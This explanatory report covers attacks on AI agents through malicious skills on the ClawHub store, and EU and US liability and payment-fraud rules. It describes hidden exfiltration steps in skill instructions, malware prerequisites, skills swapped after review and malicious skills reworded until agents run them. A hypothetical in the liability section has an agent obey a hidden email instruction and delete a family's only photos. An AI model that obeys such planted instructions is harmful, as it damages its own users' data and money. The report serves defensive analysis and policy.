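The main part of an agent's skill is a text file of instructions. The agent sees a short description of each installed skill, and when one seems to fit the task, it loads the full instructions and follows them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,453 skills listed on 31 May 2026 on ClawHub, the public store for OpenClaw skills. Only about a tenth came with program code.

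Instructions in plain English can do as much harm as code because the agent acts on them with whatever permissions it holds. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose last step tells the agent always to run a backup script, which sends the presentation to a stranger's server. Neither the instruction to make a backup nor the upload in the script looks suspicious by itself. The example seems to come from a research collection rather than a real attack, but it is easy to copy.

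A checker can't ban all skills that send data out, because many have to do so to work. In Koc and colleagues' data, 1,196 skills that ClawHub had passed as clean carried a warning about possible data theft. A typical harmless case would be a skill that emails its owner a daily summary.

### From upload to theft

At the end of January 2026, the security company Koi examined every skill on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers offered cryptocurrency tools, YouTube helpers and automatic updaters.

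An attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers gave their fake skills names close to those of popular ones, then inflated the fakes' download counts and ratings so that they ranked above the originals.

One skill for summarizing YouTube videos had professional-looking documentation that listed prerequisites. Windows users had to download a helper program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't open. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copied saved passwords, files from the desktop and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

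The skill contained only a request to install malware, not the malware itself. This old trick worked on people used to programs that require other programs. The thieves also needed no money mules, because nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. If each victim lost $200, five victims would cover a month's rent at the higher price. Koi counted skills rather than victims, and there seems to be no reliable figure for how many people lost money.

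### Why the counts disagree

Koi judged 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills malicious. Another early audit, *ClawdPwned*, found 49 "likely malicious" among 2,556.

Much of the gap comes from copies. Koi attributes 335 of its 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, and most of those differ only by a few random letters at the end of the name. They fall into about 15 groups, so counting distinct tricks would have given roughly 20. The totals also differ by 301 skills. The smaller audit may have missed most of the campaign, either because it ran before the uploads or because ClawHub had already deleted them.

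The two audits also looked for different things. *ClawdPwned* judged skills against a standard list of risks for language models, and its examples include one that collects full card details so it can shop unaided and one that manipulates votes on Reddit. None of the five skills it names appears under that name in Koi's list. The audits' high and low estimates therefore measure different quantities, and each audit probably missed skills that the other would have counted.

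Later counts vary just as much. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports malicious behaviour in about 17 percent of the skills it analysed in the first week of February. Zhao and colleagues note that the security company Snyk found some flaw in 1,467 of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another store, skills.sh, but confirmed malicious content in only 76. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which describes the same 76 cases, explains that nobody had time to check everything the scanner flagged.

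| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious | Examined | Share | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% | Confirmed cases, including copies |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | about 8% | The same, after ClawHub had grown |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% | Flagged by software, then confirmed by people |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% | ClawHub's own automatic verdict |

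The share fell mostly because ClawHub grew more than twentyfold. Two accounts had published 88 percent of the 627 malicious skills in April, so the number of attackers may have been very small throughout.

### Scanners that look for different things

ClawHub runs each skill through three scanners. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus programs and similar services, a second scanner searches for risky patterns in the text and code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to judge what the instructions would let an agent do. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found that at least one scanner had flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills in their study. Of the flagged skills, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 (1.3 percent) were flagged by all three.

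Those numbers make the scanners look worse than they are. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the store and produced 26,527 of the 29,153 single-scanner flags, because it warns about broad permissions as well as signs of malice. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206, and ClawHub judged those on other evidence, such as who had published them.

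A novice can't do much with such results. If ClawHub showed a warning on every skill that any scanner flagged, more than half of its skills would have one, and people would soon stop reading the warnings. If it required all three scanners to agree, nearly every skill would pass.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two human reviewers assess 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills that the reviewers thought somebody should look at. The reviewers also flagged about a quarter of the skills that all three scanners had passed. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, and a flag meant a concern rather than proof of theft, so these rates may not hold for the whole store.

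Users had done little checking of their own. By June, 78 percent of the skills had neither a star nor a comment, although the median skill had been downloaded about 500 times. Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems. Download counts didn't reliably predict which skills would still be listed a month later.

### Skills that change after review

A scanner can examine an add-on only as it exists at the time of the scan. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's account, reached 26,000 agents. The skill directed agents to a web page for further instructions, and AIR changed the content behind the link after the review (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). AIR sells security products, so its figure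 calls for some caution, but the method clearly works. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in add-ons for Amazon's Alexa, whose developers could change what an add-on did after Amazon approved it.

A skill can put users at risk even when its author is honest. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes skills that mention web addresses intended only as placeholders, which now lead to scams. An agent that treats one of these addresses as a real source could take its user to a scam.

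Freezing a skill's text at review would stop some of this, and so would blocking skills that fetch instructions from elsewhere. But many useful skills depend on outside services that change every day, and a reviewer can't freeze those.

### When nobody decides to install

Code signing, store pages and ratings are designed for a person who chooses what to install. Zheng and colleagues point out that OpenClaw can install and load skills from ClawHub automatically. A user who asks it to track a parcel may therefore acquire a parcel-tracking skill without seeing its name, publisher or suspicious list of prerequisites. Koi's researcher, who wrote his account of the audit in the voice of his own OpenClaw agent, describes the agent as regularly fetching new skills before anyone had asked who checked them.

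Agents may also try to install things that don't exist yet. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 web domains whose guidance files for AI pointed to names nobody had claimed. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an agent to follow the outdated instructions. Attackers can also register names that language models tend to invent.

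An agent could in principle choose more carefully than a person, since it can read every line of a skill before installing it, but attackers can word a skill to get past the agent. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used software to repeatedly reword ten malicious skills so that OpenClaw would carry them out. This worked for all ten when OpenClaw ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and for nine on Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may resist better, but as with planted instructions, wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on other copies of it.

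An automatic check against a list of known malware is an easy partial remedy. VirusTotal (2026) offered one for OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, in June. By default the agent carries on if it can't reach VirusTotal. To block known malicious files outright, users have to turn on a setting that few novices will find.

### What ClawHub changed, and where the attackers went

ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal in February. SecHub's *OpenClaw turns to VirusTotal to boost security* reports that ClawHub's maintainers warned this was "not a silver bullet", because an antivirus scan can miss a cleverly worded instruction. Attackers can also keep the malware outside the skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* lists 40 skills that only sent people to an infected site.

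By the end of May, ClawHub was using a language model to assess the three scanners' results and the publisher's record before listing a skill. Code signing was still a proposal. In June, a security company found 23 add-ons whose names falsely suggested that OpenClaw or ClawHub had made them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed the add-ons within two days, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news item. But ClawHub has become harder for outsiders to check. Xiong and Zhang lost access to its public archive of skills and to the text of users' comments during their study.

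Apple's experience suggests that manual review can keep up with a store of more than 2,000 skills, though Koi argues that it can't. Apple has described a staff of about 500 reviewing some 100,000 submissions a week, or roughly 12 minutes per submission. More than 26,000 of the skills on ClawHub in June dated from March, its busiest month, and at Apple's pace about 30 reviewers could have handled them. Thirty reviewers is a lot for an open-source project but very few for OpenAI or Meta. OpenAI reviews outside developers' apps before adding them to ChatGPT's directory. No large agent vendor seems to have published, as Google did for Chrome, how many malicious submissions it receives or misses.

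Most of the known malicious skills are gone from ClawHub itself. When Zhao and colleagues checked again on 15 July, they could still identify only 23 of their 627. That count doesn't measure new malicious uploads, and new skills of every kind had become less common after March. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported two more password stealers for Macs in late June.

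The problem seems to have grown elsewhere. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET saw a big rise in malicious toolsets for agents. Since July, an attacker has been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding-agent skills, and these copies install a password stealer on Windows. AIR still found them in 487 public code collections on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Of these collections, 413 were copies of others, so the campaign was smaller than it sounds. One of the skills was still listed on skills.sh as having passed three security audits.

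Malicious listings on ClawHub have therefore probably fallen, but there is no consistent monthly count of malicious uploads across all sources of skills. Some attackers seem to have moved to less protected sources, as attackers on Android did. This shift should benefit novices who get skills only from a vendor's own directory, provided their agents also use only that directory.

Chrome's history suggests that the worst case will come from inside a reviewed store, because most users are there. The forecast is that by the end of 2027, at least one add-on that passed review at ClawHub or in a large vendor's directory will have harmed 100,000 or more users before its removal. The number of users harmed must come from the vendor's records or notices to victims, not from download counts, so the family of cloned skills with 1.7 million downloads in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are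 hitting more victims than ever* doesn't qualify. If agents' add-ons reach tens of millions of people and nobody documents such a case, either reviewers will have done better than Google did with Chrome or vendors will have withheld the evidence.

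## What the makers of insecure software owe their users

The Blaster worm entered at least 8 million computers through a flaw in Windows, but no American court made Microsoft compensate the owners. A company whose toasters caught fire would have had to pay for the damage. For decades software makers could leave the cost of their mistakes to their customers, and in the United States they mostly still can. The European Union's liability rules change on 9 December 2026, a week after OpenAI brought dots to Europeans on its $20 plan.

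### Why insecure software sold well

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecurity on bad incentives at least as much as on bad technology. His first example was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

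The four countries in that comparison also differed in other ways. But the comparison fits Anderson's general rule that trouble is likely wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. Software makers were in the same position as the British banks.

Customers couldn't punish the makers of insecure software by buying safer products, because they couldn't tell which products were safer. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car for that, so only the bad ones stay on the market and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security can't charge more for it if buyers can't see the difference.

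Agents have this problem too. Someone who tries Muse for a week learns whether it shops well, but not whether it would resist a planted instruction. They can't look that up either, because the published tests cover models rather than complete products.

An independent certificate could help, depending on who pays for it. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, the vendor pays the evaluator and so has an incentive to pick one who asks few questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under the scheme, and he thought it had failed in all of them.

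Software companies also profited more from shipping quickly than from shipping carefully. A popular operating system attracts developers, whose programs attract more users, and people who own many programs for one system rarely switch, so the first system to get ahead tends to stay ahead. Anderson summed up the resulting approach as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considered it perfectly rational. Strict security would also have made work harder for the developers Microsoft wanted to attract, so the company left much of the work of staying safe to users.

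This part of the argument is weaker for agents. An agent works with existing mailboxes and shops, so one user gains little when others choose the same product, and switching to a rival may take only an afternoon of reconnecting accounts. Skills could tie people to one agent as programs tied them to Windows, but most are text files that a rival agent could be made to read. OpenAI launched dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse, which suggests that both companies cared about timing but doesn't show that either cut corners.

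Even a well-informed buyer would ignore harm to other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who thought that a computer owner might spend $100 to protect their own machine but not $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. A vendor competing for such customers also has little reason to spend money on preventing those attacks.

### How licences and courts protected software makers

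An American who lost work or money through faulty software could sue for breach of contract or for negligence, but software makers had a good defence to each claim.

Software makers relied on their licences to defend against contract claims. In 1993 the construction company M. A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, which came out $1.95 million too low. Timberline had already found the bug and sent a corrected version to some other customers, but its licence limited any compensation to the price of the program. Mortenson argued that it had never agreed to this limit. In 2000 the Supreme Court of Washington State sided with Timberline, ruling that Mortenson had accepted the licence by installing and using the software.

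The defence to a negligence claim was the economic loss rule. In most states, this rule prevents a person who has lost only money, without an injury or damage to other property, from suing a product's maker for negligence. The US Supreme Court gave the usual reason in a 1986 case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, which is that buyers and sellers can divide such risks in a contract and courts shouldn't rewrite the bargain.

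The same rule has blocked negligence claims by consumers. In 2011, hackers stole data from about 77 million accounts on Sony's PlayStation Network. Three years later, a federal court in California dismissed the customers' negligence claims because their losses were purely economic. Some claims under consumer protection laws survived, and Sony settled.

The reasoning behind both defences makes sense when both parties are companies with lawyers. A construction firm can negotiate a licence, or at least insure against a bad bid. A novice who installs a free program can't negotiate the licence and rarely thinks of insurance.

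Licences have never protected software makers completely. They generally don't stop people from suing over physical injuries, and many states don't let a company disclaim gross negligence. In May 2025 a Georgia judge used the gross negligence exception to let Delta Air Lines proceed with its lawsuit against CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024, which Delta says cost it $500 million. Few households could afford a lawsuit to find out whether the exception covers them.

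### What moved Microsoft

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo called "Trustworthy Computing". He told them to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features. Microsoft then halted most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched old code for flaws. The company put the cost at $100 million.

This was probably a response to two worms, Code Red and Nimda, which had spread through Microsoft's web server software in 2001. No court had ordered it. That September the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for an alternative, and a free one, Apache, was already the most popular web server in the world. Businesses that bought Windows for hundreds of servers could therefore threaten to switch, unlike families whose games ran only on Windows.

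In August 2002 a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, accused Microsoft of overstating the security of Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one password. Anderson had pointed out in 2001 that Passport kept all its users' card details in one place, which made it a huge target. Microsoft settled, and agreed to run a security programme and hire an outside auditor every two years for 20 years. Privacy groups had complained to the commission six months before the memo, but the settlement came after it. The case was also about what Microsoft had promised, so a company that promised less would have faced less risk of such a case.

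Home users waited longest for the benefits. Blaster arrived 19 months after the memo, and Microsoft turned on XP's firewall by default a year later. Pressure from large customers eventually made home computers safer, but it took more than two and a half years.

### The laws in force in December 2026

Governments have since begun to impose the duties that customers couldn't.

| Law | Main duty | Status | Does it apply to agents? |
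|---|---|---|---|
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | No shared default passwords on consumer devices | In force since 29 April 2024 | Hardly ever |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure default settings, security updates, reports of attacks | Reports since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Yes, if the agent is an app or installed program |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | From 9 December 2026, through national laws | Yes, unless it is non-commercial open source |
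| California's AB 316 | No defence that an AI system acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, but it creates no new right to sue |
| US AI LEAD Act | Federal right to sue over defective AI systems | A bill, introduced in September 2025 | It would |

The British law addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited. The maker of a camera or router must give each device its own password or have the buyer choose one. It must also provide a contact for reports of flaws and state how long it will supply security updates. The law took effect more than seven years after Mirai. It covers devices rather than separately installed programs and exempts most laptops and desktop computers, so releasing a self-hosted agent with a published default password would not break it.

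The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that it covers apps and computer programs as well as baby monitors and smartwatches. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings and, where suitable, automatic security updates that the user can turn off. If OpenClaw were a commercial product, the law would require roughly the changes that would have helped its novice users most. The act probably doesn't cover an agent that people use only through a website, but it does treat the remote computers that support an app as part of the app.

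The act's reporting duties already apply. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

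It is unclear how these deadlines apply to indirect prompt injection. The act's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness that an attacker can exploit, and an agent's tendency to obey planted text seems to qualify. But the duty to report is meant for separate flaws that the maker can fix, and nobody has fixed this one. If regulators decide that makers must report each new working attack, Europe's authorities will soon have a record of attacks on consumer agents, which the public does not have.

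American law has changed less. AB 316 prevents a company from escaping a claim by arguing that its agent acted on its own, but the person suing still has to get past the licence and the economic loss rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Congress has not passed, would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective designs. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties also want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Their proposal covers users as well as makers, so a novice could be held liable for an agent that somebody else hijacked, depending on how Congress defined misuse.

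### A right to compensation in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets anyone who suffers certain kinds of damage from a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer. The claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Europe has had this rule since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive treats it as one, whether it runs on the buyer's laptop or on the maker's computers.

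Member states must pass their own laws to put the directive into effect, and many are late. In late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Consumers normally can't sue a company under the directive until their country adopts it, so for a while consumers in Germany will have rights that those in Austria lack. Outside the EU, Northern Ireland also has to adopt the directive, CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, but the rest of the United Kingdom does not.

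### A family's photographs

Suppose a family in Munich pays for ChatGPT Plus and lets its dot work on the laptop that holds the only copy of 15 years of photographs. Somebody sends them an email with a hidden instruction to free up space by permanently deleting the picture folder. The dot reads the email and deletes the folder.

OpenAI is the manufacturer, since that term covers any company that develops a product or puts its name on one. If another firm had built the agent on OpenAI's model, the family could claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the bill.

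The directive may not yet cover this family's dots, because it applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and OpenAI released dots to the family's plan on 2 December. (The original text had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May.) But a substantially changed product counts as newly released, and in the directive's preamble the European Parliament and Council apply this rule to software updates and to AI systems that keep learning. A new model with new capabilities would probably count as a substantial change. OpenAI replaces its models often, so dots are unlikely to stay under the old rules for long.

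The family must then show that the dot was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public at large is entitled to expect. OpenAI could reply that no agent resists every planted instruction and it has never claimed otherwise. The preamble weakens this reply, because a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. A company that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

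The family's best argument might be that, because any model will sometimes be fooled, a product sold to households should keep deleted files for 30 days, as Gmail does with messages.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would probably fail for prompt injection, which OpenAI's security chief called an unsolved problem in October 2025. The defence doesn't cover a defect that could have been discovered, even if nobody knew how to fix it.

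Proof is difficult because the records of what the dot read and did are on OpenAI's computers. Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over the relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works.

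OpenAI can't reduce its share of the liability by pointing to the criminal who wrote the email. It could point to the family's own negligence, for example if the dot had asked permission to delete the folder and a parent had tapped "allow". But the preamble includes lapses of concentration in the use a manufacturer should foresee. Yan's experiment on approval requests would help the family show that this lapse was foreseeable.

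So the family has a reasonable case, although Nicolas (2026) rightly cautions in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts have not yet decided which software errors justify compensation. Even if the family won, the award would be modest.

| What the agent does | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Deletes private photographs that have no backup | The cost of recovering them, and more only where national law allows |
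| Deletes photographs that the family can restore free of charge | None |
| Deletes a professional photographer's wedding pictures | None, because the files were for work |
| Sends the photographs to a stranger | None, though data protection law may apply |
| Spends the family's money | None, because the loss is purely financial |

German law rarely awards money for distress unless somebody has suffered harm to their body, health or freedom, so the family would probably get nothing for the loss of irreplaceable pictures. If a recovery firm charged €600 (an invented figure) and found half the files, the family could get the €600 back. At 100 such cases a year, OpenAI would owe €60,000, less than the cost of employing one engineer. The directive gives people a remedy for this kind of harm, but gives a large company almost no financial reason to change its product. A consumer group could combine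 the claims, which would at least make them worth a lawyer's time.

The last two rows of the table matter most for agents, because agents handle mail and money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also stresses that the directive does not cover lost money, and reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses an AI agent causes.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to sue over AI under each country's ordinary negligence rules. Those rules can cover some of these other losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 the Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak argued that when a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold its maker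 liable. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The AI Act regulates companies and can lead to fines, but it doesn't compensate people whose agents gave away their passport scans.

### If the agent is free and open source

Suppose the family had installed OpenClaw instead. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. heise online's *Update for liability law* explains that Germany adopted the exemption so that incalculable liability would not stifle community projects. Publishing code in a public repository isn't commercial in itself, and the EU presumes that software from a non-profit organisation isn't commercial. The family would therefore probably have no claim against the OpenClaw project, even if one of its defaults had caused the loss.

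The family might still be able to sue a hosting company that sold them a server with OpenClaw already installed, because that company is responsible for the whole package, including the free part. They could also sue the company whose paid model ran the agent, since a model is software too. They would have to show that the model was defective, and its maker would answer that OpenClaw, not the model, gave the agent the power to delete files without a way to restore them. A claim against the author of a free skill would usually fail for the same reason as one against OpenClaw.

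Even with a commercial product, a court can reduce compensation if a self-hosting owner negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm. Judging by how slowly OpenClaw's owners installed fixes, this would affect many people. With a dot, OpenAI controls the updates and stays responsible for defects that appear after the sale.

The exemption leaves novices with the least legal protection when they use the kind of agent with the weakest technical protection. The Cyber Resilience Act narrows this gap slightly because, according to ENISA, it requires organisations that support open-source projects to report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. The OpenClaw Foundation is probably one of these organisations.

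### What the terms of service leave to the user

Agents come with licences much like Timberline's. In its 2025 general terms for American consumers, OpenAI offered the service "as is" and limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. In its own terms, Anthropic set the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments, and it warned users that actions Claude took for them might contain errors or not work as intended. OpenClaw's code carries the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence under which the developers accept no liability.

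| Product | Most that an American user could recover under the terms | For someone paying $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 12 months of payments, or $100 | $240 |
| Claude | 6 months of payments, or $100 | $120 |
| OpenClaw | Nothing | Nothing |

These terms predate dots, and courts can refuse to enforce such limits in some circumstances. They are close to what software companies have offered since the 1980s, although an agent can do far more damage than a word processor. A family in Ohio that lost its photographs would face a $240 limit. OpenAI's terms also sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred customers from suing as a group. The family would then have to persuade an arbitrator that deleted pictures are damaged property and not merely an economic loss.

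In Europe such a limit has no effect on a claim under the new directive, because a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or reduce what it owes an injured person. The two families have the same losses, and the one in Munich might recover only a few hundred euros more, but this protection is probably the biggest difference between them.

### Who should be responsible

The simplest argument for making vendors liable follows from Anderson's rule about cash machines. OpenAI can add a 30-day bin for every user at once, while each family would need to know that the bin was missing and find a substitute. The vendor can also spread the cost of rare accidents over millions of subscriptions, as an insurer would. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework, but only for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

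Makers of agents prefer to speak of shared responsibility. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, divides the work among several parties in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published in June 2026. It says that model developers should train models to resist planted instructions, and that companies offering agents to the public should isolate them, limit their permissions and watch for unusual behaviour. Toolmakers and the websites that agents visit also have responsibilities. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access it gets, and the forum notes that the damage from a failure grows with the permissions they grant.

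Much of this is right. OpenAI can't know which folder matters most to a family, and someone who gives an agent access to their entire laptop has made a riskier choice than someone who gives it access to a calendar. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the European Parliament's Brando Benifei, who wants a new liability law, also acknowledges that it is difficult to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product.

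But the forum's plan, which lists who should do what, doesn't settle who pays when two parties fail. It also gives users a job that most novices can't do well. The forum concedes that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. The European rule for cases where several manufacturers are liable handles this better. The injured person can recover full compensation from one company, which then claims a share from the others, so responsibility is shared among parties that have lawyers and records.

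AI Village's *Agents Are Powertools* draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Its author, a security specialist, compares an agent to a table saw and thinks people should have training before they use one. Users will connect their email and assume the agent won't delete any, because no one would think to tell a human assistant not to. He thinks the awkward setup of early agents kept unprepared people out, and that making it easier did harm. He may be right about that, but Meta has already given a free agent to millions of people. Training also did very little to stop hospital staff from clicking on phishing emails, and he admits experts are having accidents too.

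Small developers make the most serious objection to liability. Januschewsky, an Austrian who builds his own programs with Claude Code, was about to start testing his first app meant for other people, days after the new rules take effect. He thinks they matter more to businesses like his than the AI Act does. He will be liable for defects even if he worked carefully, and European countries cannot cap the amount. A free tool offered on a company's website probably doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, and he thinks an open-source project that a business rebuilds and gives to its customers doesn't either.

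The directive does little for someone in his position. A small software maker can get a larger company that uses its code to waive any claim against it, but it can't do the same with consumers. A flaw that costs OpenAI an unnoticeable sum could close a one-person firm that has no insurance. Heavy liability might therefore leave the market to the largest companies, which Anderson expected anyway for other reasons. But most claims over lost data would be for the cost of recovery, which limits the risk to the maker of a small app that can't injure anyone. Insurance that costs little for a calculator app and a lot for an agent that can erase a disk would put roughly the right amount of pressure on each maker.

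Hardly any country has tried liability for software, so there is little evidence on whether it makes software safer. Microsoft's history suggests that regulators and large customers will change consumer agents before individual lawsuits do. Regulators can also act quickly. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check.

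On that basis, a regulator's order or settlement will make Meta or OpenAI change a default or a permission in Muse or dots by the end of 2027, before any court orders either company to compensate a consumer for data its agent deleted. The prediction about courts is the safer one, because courts are slow. The Commission must keep a public database of final appeal judgments under the directive, so a ruling at that level will be easy to find. If a court orders compensation first, individual claims are a stronger force than they were in the PC era. If neither happens by the end of 2027, the new laws will have left the two companies about as free to choose their defaults as Microsoft was in 2001.

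## Who bears the loss when money is taken or misspent

European product liability law doesn't cover money that an agent wastes or sends to a thief, so users who want it back mostly have to rely on payment rules. Those rules have differed between countries since the 1970s, which gives some evidence of how security depends on who pays for fraud.

### Phantom withdrawals

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 requires an American bank to prove that a customer authorised a disputed transfer. In 1980 a New York court believed Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer who denied making cash withdrawals, over the bank's expert, who insisted she must have made them. Many American banks later fitted their cash machines with cameras, which could show who had taken the money.

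British banks denied that their systems could be at fault. They told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card. John Munden, a police constable, complained to the Halifax building society about six withdrawals, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. He won his appeal in 1996, after the Halifax refused to let the defence's expert, Ross Anderson, examine its computers.

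In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson had already studied how such withdrawals happened. He found that most frauds came from badly built systems and bad management, and that thieves rarely broke any codes. He calculated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect employees to steal a card and PIN about twice every working day. A bank that could blame the victim had little reason to look for the culprit, whereas American banks, in his view, spent less on security but spent it on things that worked.

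The evidence for that comparison is uneven. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals and collected statements from victims, so he had good evidence that British banks were careless. But he had no comparable counts of fraud in the two countries, and a bank that treats complaints as lies won't record many frauds. Lawyers for hundreds of customers suing British banks had also hired him as an expert.

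### Two kinds of fraud

Suppose a caller pretends to work for your bank. If he gets your password and moves $2,000 himself, the payment is unauthorised, because you didn't make or agree to it. If he persuades you to move the $2,000 to a "safe account" that belongs to him, the payment is authorised, even though you agreed only because he lied.

American law protects customers well against unauthorised payments. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and bank transfers, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. A customer who reports the fraud in time typically loses no more than $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Neither cap applies to a bank transfer that a swindler persuaded the customer to make.

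British law also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments. Until 7 October 2024, refunds for authorised push payment fraud, the British name for scams like the "safe account", depended on a voluntary code. Since then, banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000 per claim, though a bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Before this rule, the receiving bank, which had opened the account for the thief or a mule, had little financial reason to be more careful.

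In the months before the reimbursement rule, victims recovered 60 percent of their losses. Their chances depended heavily on their bank, and Payment Expert (2026) reports a gap of 61 percentage points between the best and worst of the 14 largest banking groups. In the first year under the rule, banks returned £173 million, or 88 percent of the money lost to scams it covered. At the old rate, they would have returned about £118 million. But Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) shows that the rule covered only 188,000 of about 269,000 claims, so the 88 percent excludes about 81,000 claims.

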